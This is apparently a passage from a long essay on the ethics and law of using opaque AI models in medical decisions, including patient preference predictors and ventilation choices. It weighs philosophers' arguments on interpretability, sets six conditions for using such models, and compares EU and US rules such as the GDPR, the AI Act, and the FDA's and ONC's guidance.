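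By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed a detailed prototype of their own predictor. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a tool that learns from a person's answers to structured scenarios and shows which values led to each recommendation. The team is extending an early prototype into a proof of concept. The tool's design avoids some of the problems with old emails, but people have to use it before they lose capacity.

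### When families treat the prediction as the decision

Supporters usually describe the predictor as an aid that families are free to ignore. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* doubts that it would remain optional in practice. Courts give priority to substituted judgment when there is evidence of what the patient would have chosen, so doctors might feel bound to follow a tool that is presented as supplying that evidence. Relatives facing a terrible choice may also welcome a direct, numerical answer.

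This problem is harder to avoid when predictions are also meant to ease relatives' distress. A prediction might comfort S's husband by confirming what he already believed. But if it comforts him because he no longer feels responsible for the decision, he has probably stopped questioning the prediction. Her parents might then find it harder to be heard, even if they knew something about S that was missing from the model's data.

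Before any hospital uses a predictor, researchers could test whether families would notice when it is wrong. They could ask volunteers which treatments they would want, show each volunteer's partner a prediction that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and count how often the partners object. The Swiss survey and the tests of GPT-4 measured how often the models were right, but not whether families would notice the errors.

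## Ethical conditions for using a model that people cannot fully follow

Relatives who would not notice a wrong prediction might still be justified in relying on the predictor if it is accurate often enough. Patients already rely on many things in medicine that they cannot follow. Philosophers disagree about how far this justifies using an opaque decision model, and the answer depends largely on whether anyone can check its results.

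### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, whether a model works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. People expect experts to explain themselves because they have fields like structural engineering in mind. An engineer knows why a bridge stands and can work out how changing the design would affect it. Doctors often lack this kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood.

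Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that if a simpler model is less accurate, patients suffer more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests, so a blanket preference for simple models is "a lethal prejudice". London still wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks it has passed tests for, as they do with drugs, and wants trials that measure what happens to patients.

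One of London's examples also shows where the argument is weak. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have taken that care away. Caruana's team preferred a readable model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network was right about patients who get standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question.

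That is true, but someone has to notice that the question is different. Comparing the network's predictions with past outcomes would not reveal the problem. A trial might, though perhaps only after patients with asthma had come to harm. Anyone who read a list of weights would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and ask why. London's argument also depends on observable outcomes. Doctors knew that aspirin worked because patients told them the pain had gone, but a patient who dies after doctors wrongly withhold ventilation can't report the mistake.

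In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to the charge of lethal prejudice partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer a model they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. Suppose clinicians are right for 70% of patients on their own, an opaque model for 85% and an interpretable one for 82%. If clinicians follow the opaque model half the time and the interpretable one 90% of the time, regardless of the patient, they will be right for 77.5% of patients with the opaque model and 80.8% with the interpretable one, so the less accurate model helps more people. This reply depends on how clinicians behave, and training might persuade them to follow the opaque model more often.

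### Trust in a reliable process

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a theory, computational reliabilism, of why a good record justifies trust. On this view, doctors may believe a model's result if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. For a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, evidence of reliability would include comparisons with known answers and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on arbitrary modelling choices, the record of earlier programs, and the judgment of experts, none of which requires anyone to follow the calculation.

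They also doubt that explanations would help. A second procedure produces the heatmap or simplified decision tree that is supposed to show how an opaque model works, and the doctor needs a reason to trust that procedure too. This is a good argument against explanations that developers add afterwards, but it does not apply to a model that people can read directly, such as the Child–Pugh score, whose points table is the whole model.

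Durán and Jongsma accept that doctors can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. If a model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once to keep the baby safe, while another may wait for symptoms for the same reason, because antibiotics have side effects. The doctors cannot tell from the prediction which of them is right.

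Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that a model can make this kind of choice without anyone noticing. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to find out whether the recommendation assumes that living longer is worth more pain. They also argue that a reliable model can become unreliable. In their example, a model correctly learns that patients near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. After the factory closes, the model overestimates the danger to people who live there. Some have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them, and hospitals may not realise it was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the problem.

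A model can also be reliable overall but unreliable for a particular group. For example, adding laboratory results made an emergency model miss more of the patients who needed admission but had not been tested. A good overall record gives a doctor much less reason to trust the model for patients in such a group than for others.

### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

Families usually accept a consultant's judgment without asking how the consultant's brain produced it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that it is inconsistent to demand more of a machine. People often do not know why they decided as they did, and the reasons they give afterwards can hide the real ones. Even judges, who have to give reasons, seem about as vulnerable to prejudicial publicity as jurors. Listeners don't always examine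 reasons closely. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about algorithms than about human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues want machine decisions to be explained the way people explain their own. Someone who asks why Mary stayed in on Saturday wants to hear that she is saving for a house, not which of her neurons fired. An explanation of a model's decision can similarly list the facts that counted most, or state what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They think the standard for explanations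 should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill separates the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, critics are wrong to ask for more transparency from AI. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. Similarly, if two witnesses are equally vague, a court can still ask for more detail from the one who is able to give it.

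Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that machine decisions can often be explained more fully than human ones. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An everyday explanation is that the control system pushed the nose down because it registered the nose as too high. This is accurate but does little to prevent another crash. The useful explanation is that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which failed. Engineers can inspect and change such a design, but nobody can redesign a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for what their machines do than for what other people do, and should hold machines to a higher standard.

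They also argue that a model's decisions sometimes can't be explained in everyday terms. An image model might depend on a quantity such as $x_1^7x_4\sqrt[3]{x_5}/x_2^3$, where each $x$ is the colour of a pixel, and this matches no ordinary reason. The example shows that some models fail the human standard, but not that the standard for machines should be higher. The argument from responsibility is better, and the UK liver score supports it. Cancer seemed to lengthen life in that score because of a design fault, a gap between two baselines, which a list of the facts that counted most for one patient would not have revealed.

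Zerilli and colleagues make two concessions to their critics. To the worry that one algorithm can affect millions of people, they reply that a supreme court can too, so both should meet a high standard. By that reasoning, a score that ranks patients nationwide should come with reasons as public as a supreme court's. They also accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified for AI that was much more accurate and less biased than people. AI has improved a great deal since 2018, so this exception may now cover many more tasks.

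### The right to an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He cannot influence the rules, adjust his behaviour to them or challenge a mistake. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy, and argues that people have a strong claim to it within unavoidable institutions that hold power over them. In her view, people have a right to explanations if they need them to protect their informed self-advocacy and providing them is not too burdensome.

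Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough to dispute a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they would need to know why an employer thought the test was relevant before they could dispute it.

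A full account of every calculation would be expensive, and few people could use it. Vredenburgh therefore asks for a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, with free help from experts. Such a description could have helped people check the results of an Australian welfare algorithm, which looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The algorithm would count $1,000 for every fortnight, and she could be told to repay benefits that she had correctly claimed while out of work. She could spot the mistake from a one-sentence description of the rule, without seeing any code.

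*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no such right. Cordasco and Véliz argue more specifically that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation. They argue that an explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is true and they can check it. In some decisions, nobody can state the criteria in advance because the decision-makers have to discover what matters, and requiring full explanations would make those decisions worse. They still think that legality, fairness or trust can make an explanation necessary.

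This objection is weak for organ allocation, where an institution must choose its criteria before it can build a score. It is stronger for predicting a patient's wishes, because what mattered most to her may not be on any list of criteria. Self-advocacy also works differently in a hospital, where a patient can't lower her bilirubin to suit the rules and an unconscious patient can't challenge anything. Her relatives need the explanation on her behalf, mainly so they can catch mistakes.

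### Reasons that other people can accept

An institution can explain itself fully and still give reasons that people reject. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) imagines a bank that has to justify its credit score to a customer it refused a loan. If the bank's own standards decide whether the justification is adequate, accountability becomes a formality, but if the customer's standards decide, a customer with unusual views could object to even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns proposes the standard of public reason, which requires people who hold power to justify its use by principles that all reasonable people can accept, such as equality of opportunity.

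A hospital could meet this standard by explaining that its model aims to follow patients' own wishes, but not by appealing to a religious doctrine about the sanctity of life. However, the model also has to use some number for how much worse it is to withhold wanted treatment than to give unwanted treatment, and public reason does not determine that number. One reasonable person might say it is twice as bad, and another might say ten times.

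The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way to handle this kind of disagreement in the 1990s, when they were studying how insurers and public health systems ration care. People who cannot agree on a principle may still accept a decision that comes from a fair process. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for one:

- The institution publishes its decisions and its reasons for them.
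- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
- People can challenge decisions, and the institution revises them when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Someone makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

A model with hundreds of inputs could satisfy all four conditions, because none of them requires the public to follow its calculations. The main difficulty is deciding who counts as fair-minded, since a committee could dismiss its critics as unreasonable. The conditions also suit policies better than predictions about one person. A hospital can adopt a fair policy after exemplary consultation and still wrongly withhold treatment from a patient because someone misfiled a letter.

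### When a simple model does nearly as well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes a common assumption in this debate, that institutions must give up accuracy to get a model that people can follow. She argues that for high-stakes decisions they often don't have to, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as diagnoses and test results.

HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues on the difference between interpretable and explainable AI. An interpretable model is one that people can read. With explainable AI, an opaque model makes the decisions, and a readable one approximates its results. Rudin objects to relying on such approximations. If the readable model agrees with the opaque one for 90% of patients, its account is wrong for the other 10%, and someone reading only the explanation can't tell which patients those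 are. If it agreed for everyone, the hospital could use the readable model and discard the opaque one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* counters that approximations can improve users' understanding and make clinicians working with AI more accurate. Both points can be true, because a tool may help doctors on average and still give a particular family a false reason for a decision.

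One of Rudin's examples is a three-rule model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone who reads the rules can see that they treat men aged 18 to 20 differently from women of the same age, and can object to that.

Many different models can be almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. In 2022, Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argued that when the set of such models is large, it probably includes a simple one. In their experiments, different fitting methods tended to reach similar accuracy when the set was large. A hospital can therefore fit several kinds of model as an easy first check. If they all perform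 about equally well, a simple model may exist and is worth searching for.

These sets can be large partly because outcomes involve chance. If two patients with identical records have different outcomes, no formula can predict both correctly. This limits accuracy, and many formulas will come close to the limit. Small tests also can't distinguish such models. Suppose an opaque model makes correct yes-or-no predictions for 810 of 1,000 patients and a readable one for 800. Their predictions differ for 100 patients, and the opaque model is correct for 55 of these and the readable one for 45. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time.

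The evidence from hospital records mostly supports Rudin. The short cardiac arrest models and the readable kidney rules were almost as accurate as the more complex models. But the kidney rules had a 9% higher average cost, so a small gap in accuracy can matter more than it seems. The shortest cardiac models also underestimated survival among patients with a low chance of survival. Rudin's claim is much harder to apply to scans and free text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own.

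The choice of model matters to the 100 patients about whom the two models disagree, even though the models are almost equally accurate. The hospital can't use accuracy to decide which model to use for these patients, so it has a good reason to pick the one whose decisions they can dispute.

### Six conditions

Together these arguments support six conditions for using an opaque model to decide someone's treatment.

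1. No model that people can follow does nearly as well. Rudin's evidence makes it reasonable to look for one, and Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument about responsibility makes looking the developers' job. They should decide what "nearly" means before they see the results, because London is right that patients pay for lost accuracy.
2. The institution has measured the gain on the decisions it will actually make. This follows from London's demand for tests of each specific use, and from Durán and Jongsma's view that trust depends on reliability. The pneumonia network was reliable for predicting deaths under standard care, but nobody had shown that it could safely choose who got that care.
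3. The target and the value choices are public. Binns's argument supports this, as do Daniels and Sabin's conditions on publishing relevant reasons. It also answers Véliz and colleagues' worry about values hidden in a recommendation.
4. Someone monitors errors by group for as long as the model is in use. A reliable process can stop being reliable, as in the factory example, or be unreliable for a small group all along.
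5. Patients or their relatives can contest a result before it causes irreversible harm. Vredenburgh's argument and Daniels and Sabin's condition on appeals both support this. A successful appeal is no use to a patient who has already died.
6. A named person answers for the result. Zerilli and colleagues argue that machines do not need the threat of punishment to behave well, but the people who choose, configure and keep using them might. Verfassungsblog argues that holding public agencies to the human standard of explanation keeps them fully responsible for a decision, however they produced it.

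These conditions can also do harm. A hospital that spends two years searching for a readable model may deny patients a better opaque one in the meantime. Zerilli and colleagues' principle that standards should rise with the stakes is a sensible limit on them. A model used to decide who gets a reminder letter needs far less scrutiny than one used to decide who gets a ventilator.

### Adding notes from family interviews

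In the earlier ventilation example, 30 of 100 patients had a refusal on file, and 20 of those 30 would still refuse. Suppose staff interview the relatives of these 30 and use the notes to divide the patients into two groups of 15. In the first group, relatives remember the patient repeating the refusal, and 14 of the 15 patients would still refuse. In the second, relatives don't remember the patient repeating it, and 6 of the 15 patients would still refuse.

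If wrongly withholding ventilation counts as 4 units of harm and wrongly giving it counts as 1, the hospital should withhold it only when the chance of refusal is above 80%. Without the notes, the hospital therefore treats everyone, for a total of 40 units. With the notes, the chance is 93% in one group of patients with a refusal on file and 40% in the other. Withholding ventilation from the first group adds 4 units, because one patient would have accepted it. Treating the second group adds 6, and treating the 70 patients with no refusal on file adds 20, for a total of 30. Compared with treating everyone, 14 patients avoid ventilation they did not want, but one who wanted it dies without it.

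| How the hospital weighs mistakes | Refusal on file only | Refusal on file and interview notes |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 30 | 27 |
| Wrongly withholding four times as bad | 40 | 30 |
| Wrongly treating twice as bad | 50 | 50 |

The notes are most useful to a hospital that is especially worried about wrongly withholding treatment, because they identify the few patients for whom it can be confident enough to withhold it. They add nothing for a hospital that considers wrongly giving treatment twice as bad as wrongly withholding it. A hospital should therefore publish how it weighs the two errors along with its decision rule.

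People can easily follow a rule that doctors withhold ventilation if the file contains a refusal and relatives remember the patient repeating it. A new data source has improved the decisions without making the model opaque. Even if a language model sorted the notes, a relative could read them and check whether it had sorted them correctly.

However, the hospital does not yet have enough evidence of the gain. If the true rate of refusal in the first group were 80%, withholding would be no better than treating. Even then, a sample of 15 would include at least 14 refusals about 17% of the time. Finding 140 refusals among 150 patients would be much more convincing. Staff could collect this evidence by interviewing volunteers' relatives and comparing the notes with the volunteers' own answers.

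Monitoring by group should include patients with no relatives. If 10 of the 30 patients have nobody to interview but are otherwise similar to the rest, the benefit drops from 10 to about 7, and those 10 patients get none of it. Staff should also check whether the notes are less accurate when relatives speak through an interpreter.

Before withholding ventilation, the hospital could provide it to the first group for two days while relatives and a second doctor review the notes. If two days of unwanted ventilation count as a tenth of a full course, this adds 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 to the total harm. Finding the one patient who would accept ventilation removes 4, bringing the total to 27.4. Considering harm alone, the review is worth doing if it has more than a 35% chance of finding that patient. Vredenburgh's argument would support some form of review even if the chance were a little lower, because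 the family has a claim to challenge the decision. The doctor who signs the final order should be accountable for it.

With a larger test and a review of this kind, the hospital could justify using the notes.

### The same gain from private messages

Suppose a model instead analyses the patients' private messages and divides the 30 patients into the same two groups. The cost again falls from 40 to 30. But the messaging service allows only software to process the messages, so no relative, doctor or auditor can review them.

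Interviews with relatives achieve the same measured gain as the messages, but in a form that people can follow. Under the conditions, the hospital therefore has no reason to use the messages when relatives are available. The decision is harder when a patient has nobody to interview.

For this patient, the hospital can still test the model on volunteers, publish the target and the weights, and name a responsible doctor. But it cannot give her a real chance to contest the result. Someone who read the messages might see that she was joking or quoting a film, or that her brother had borrowed her phone, but if nobody can read them, these mistakes will go uncorrected.

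The gain is also fragile because it depends on only one of the 15 patients in the first group wanting ventilation. If three wanted it, withholding it would cause 3 × 4 = 12 units of harm, the same as treating all 15, and using the messages would bring no gain. If four wanted it, withholding would cause 16 units and treating would cause 11. A change in how people write messages could cause this increase, and the hospital might never find out, because the patients who could reveal the mistake would be dead. New tests on volunteers might detect a general decline in accuracy, but not an error about one patient.

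The hospital can't avoid the problem by using the messages only for reversible decisions. Without the messages it treats everyone, so whenever they change a decision, the hospital withholds treatment from someone it would have treated.

The answer therefore does change, and the hospital should not withhold ventilation on the basis of messages that nobody can review. If the figures are right and none of the patients has relatives, this does serious harm, because 14 in every 100 will get ventilation they would have refused in order to protect one who wants it. London's argument makes that harm hard to dismiss, and it might be too great if doctors could keep checking the figures on real patients. They can do this for an opaque model that looks for cancer in scans, since biopsies and later scans show many of its mistakes, but not for patients who die because of the prediction.

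A patient's own consent could change the answer again. Suppose she had checked and approved the model's predictions while she was well, as in the proposal for directives drafted by a model, and had asked the hospital to follow them without letting anyone read her messages. The hospital could then rely on her instruction. Without it, staff could still treat the result as a reason to search harder, for example by contacting an old friend or her family doctor. If they found a refusal that people could read and question, they could act on that.

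## What law and official rules require

The law already requires some of these conditions, but which ones apply depends on the country, the model's purpose and how closely people follow its output. European courts have concentrated on what affected people can find out. The main US rules concern what developers tell clinicians and hospitals.

### SyRI, the Dutch fraud detector

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. A law that took effect in 2014 let agencies such as town councils and the tax office pool their files for a SyRI project. They could use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on new laws, found it hard to think of any personal data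 that the list left out.

A foundation linked the files, replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, and more points for unlikely ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a threshold. Government analysts examined the flagged cases, with the names restored, and reported some to the agencies as worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person about the report, though people could ask whether they were on the register.

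Several civil rights groups sued, and the Hague District Court ruled in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law violated the right to private life. The government had told the court that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, but refused to reveal the model or the warning signs because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not verify the government's description.

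The judges accepted that the government had a pressing need to fight fraud and could use new technology to do it. They objected that outsiders could not verify how SyRI worked. People the system flagged could not defend themselves, and others could not tell whether the government had used their data properly. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The model might have linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and nobody outside could check whether it did. The analysts' review did not solve this, because their way of choosing cases was also secret.

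The court also criticised the approval process, in which each agency judged whether a project needed its own files but no independent body reviewed the whole combination beforehand. Any model with many sources can have this problem. A laboratory, a family doctor and a census office could each have a good reason to share their data with a hospital, without anyone checking whether the model needed all of it or what the combination might reveal. The government cited earlier Dutch cases that had allowed agencies to link files, but the court replied that those involved limited data and objective criteria.

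The court declared the parts of the law about SyRI non-binding for the groups that won and the people they represented. It left the agencies' general power to exchange data in place and did not order the government to publish the model. It suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for a model's lack of transparency, so a government could perhaps keep a model secret from the public if an independent body inspected it. The court considered SyRI's faults together, so it is unclear whether any one of them would have been enough on its own. A court might be more lenient with an organ score, since patients usually want doctors to use their data to treat them.

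### The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet

An Austrian phone company refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment had found her not creditworthy.

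The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An expert for the Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to check what the company told her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It ruled that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could easily understand, of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to challenge the decision. The court added that a company must explain even a complicated calculation.

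The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different facts about her would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The online calculator for the UK liver score gives patients this kind of information, but it does not reveal the score's five-year limit. That limit is surely one of the principles the score applies, so under this ruling an institution would have good reason to disclose it too. The ruling does not bind British courts, because the UK had already left the EU.

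Dun & Bradstreet argued that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would expose other people's data. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. CK might therefore never see the formula, but a judge could use it to check whether the company's explanation was true.

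This right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital probably could not avoid the duty to explain by having a doctor sign whatever the model recommends. But if the doctor weighs the score against other evidence, the patient may have no right to an explanation under this rule, and patients rarely know whether the doctor did so.

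The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, though EU countries can make their own rules for such data. If a hospital withholds ventilation from a patient and she dies, her family may have no right under the GDPR to learn the reasons for that decision.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places stricter duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment before sale. A points table that doctors drew up by hand would probably not count as AI under the Act.

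The record-keeping duties help auditors. Developers must document how they built and tested the system and where its data came from, and the system must log its operation automatically. Hospitals and other users must keep the logs for at least six months. Developers must also check that the training data suit the system's purpose and represent the people it will be used on.

The Act requires a system to be clear enough for clinicians to interpret its results and use them properly. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. These requirements do not call for a formula that a doctor could calculate by hand.

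Article 86 gives patients a separate right to ask for a clear explanation of a system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a system used for one of the listed purposes and the patient believes the decision significantly harms their health, safety or basic rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even when a doctor makes the final decision. But it does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, and it is unclear whether ranking patients for an organ counts as deciding who is eligible for healthcare.

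The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains these duties, but it depends on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk, so patients may struggle to use it before December 2027.

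### The FDA's test of independent review

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must use ordinary medical information and not analyse images or continuous signals. It must advise health professionals but leave the decision to them. It must also let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

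FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance on this exemption, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from three weeks earlier. It is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law. FDA recommends that developers meet the independent review test by explaining in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the current patient. FDA applies these recommendations to complex and proprietary software too, and advises putting the most important information first to avoid overloading the clinician.

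A clinician therefore doesn't need to be able to repeat the calculation, but does need enough time to review its basis. In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails this test because people under time pressure are more likely to follow its advice without checking it. By this reasoning, a sepsis alert could fail no matter how well it is documented. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not settled which decisions count as urgent. For example, a surgeon with 45 minutes to decide whether to accept an organ might have time to read a summary but not to question it.

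Adding a data source can also change how FDA treats software, as its example of predicting deaths after a lung transplant shows.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year from the patient's clinical details and published evidence | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Does the same, but adds medical images, genomic data or other sources not well understood for this purpose | Oversees it as a device |
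| Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care | Oversees it as a device |

Whether software qualifies for the exemption depends more on the kind of source it uses than on the number of inputs. Software that uses 28 ordinary diagnoses and blood results might qualify, while software that uses only a patient's age and a CT image would not.

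Software that fails the test can still be sold legally, but FDA can oversee it and may require the developer to get clearance or approval first. In effect, developers can either make their software easy enough for clinicians to check or let FDA check it. This is close to London's view that good tests can justify using a model that doctors cannot follow.

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their families, so a predictor of a patient's wishes could not qualify if it advised her daughter directly. But it is unclear whether such a predictor is a medical device, since predicting what someone would choose is different from diagnosing or treating an illness. In one of its examples, FDA allows "patient preferences" as an input to a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that a clinician reviews and finalises.

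### The US rule on disclosing data sources

Another US rule requires developers to disclose what predictive tools in health records are based on, but it is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for record software, issued the rule in 2023. It covers tools that learn from training data and produce a prediction or recommendation, whatever their level of risk (DLA Piper, *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program*, 2023).

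According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers of certified health software that offers a decision model have had to give users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These include who built and paid for the model, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. The rule has a wide reach because 99% of hospitals reported having certified record software in 2024.

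ONC meant these disclosures for clinicians. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), it encouraged them to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" The rule gave patients no similar right, and Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give only a limited set of users access to the information.

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of proven clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the disclosures. ONC published its final rule on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, developers will no longer have to provide any source attributes or follow ONC's risk management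 requirements for predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

ONC's point about usefulness is partly right. A busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 facts about a model, and none of them explains why one patient got a particular score. But these facts could help a hospital decide whether to buy the model, and an auditor would need them to know where to look for errors. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 80 should know if a tool was trained on much younger people. The hospital association represents the organisations that buy these tools, so its wish to keep the disclosures is some evidence that they were useful.

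Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group may get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers may still have duties under FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. Developers who want their software to qualify for the exemption under FDA's test have another reason to describe their data.

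### Which kinds of opacity are legal

The table compares how these EU and US rules treat different kinds of opacity. Other laws, such as those on medical negligence, may add duties.

| Kind of opacity | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| The patient cannot follow the formula | Permitted, but some patients have a right to a plain explanation | Permitted |
| The developer keeps the formula secret | Permitted, but a regulator or court can demand to see it | Permitted |
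| Nobody explains the decision to the patient | Forbidden if the patient asks and the decision was fully automated; Article 86 adds a right for the listed uses | Permitted |
| The clinician cannot review the basis for a recommendation | Forbidden for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply, if clinicians cannot interpret the output | Permitted, but FDA can oversee the software as a device |
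| The hospital does not know what data the model learned from | High-risk systems will need documentation | Forbidden for tools from developers of certified record software until 28 December 2026, then mostly left to contracts |

None of these rules limits the number of inputs or requires an institution to choose a readable model that performs nearly as well. A hospital in the EU could therefore use a model with hundreds of inputs when three would be enough, if it could justify using the data and meet its duties to explain the results. The Hague court came closest to a limit when it asked whether anyone had reviewed the need for all the data together.

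The two systems differ greatly in how they treat the model that reads private messages to predict whether a patient would refuse ventilation. The GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so an EU hospital would normally need a doctor to make a real decision. But the doctor could not read the messages and would have little basis for disagreeing with the model. After the SCHUFA ruling, it is unclear whether a hospital decision made this way would still count as fully automated.

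In the US, the same model would fail FDA's test of independent review, because no clinician could examine the messages behind its prediction. If the model counts as a medical device, FDA could require the developer to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. If the model is not a device, neither US rule would stop a hospital from using it.
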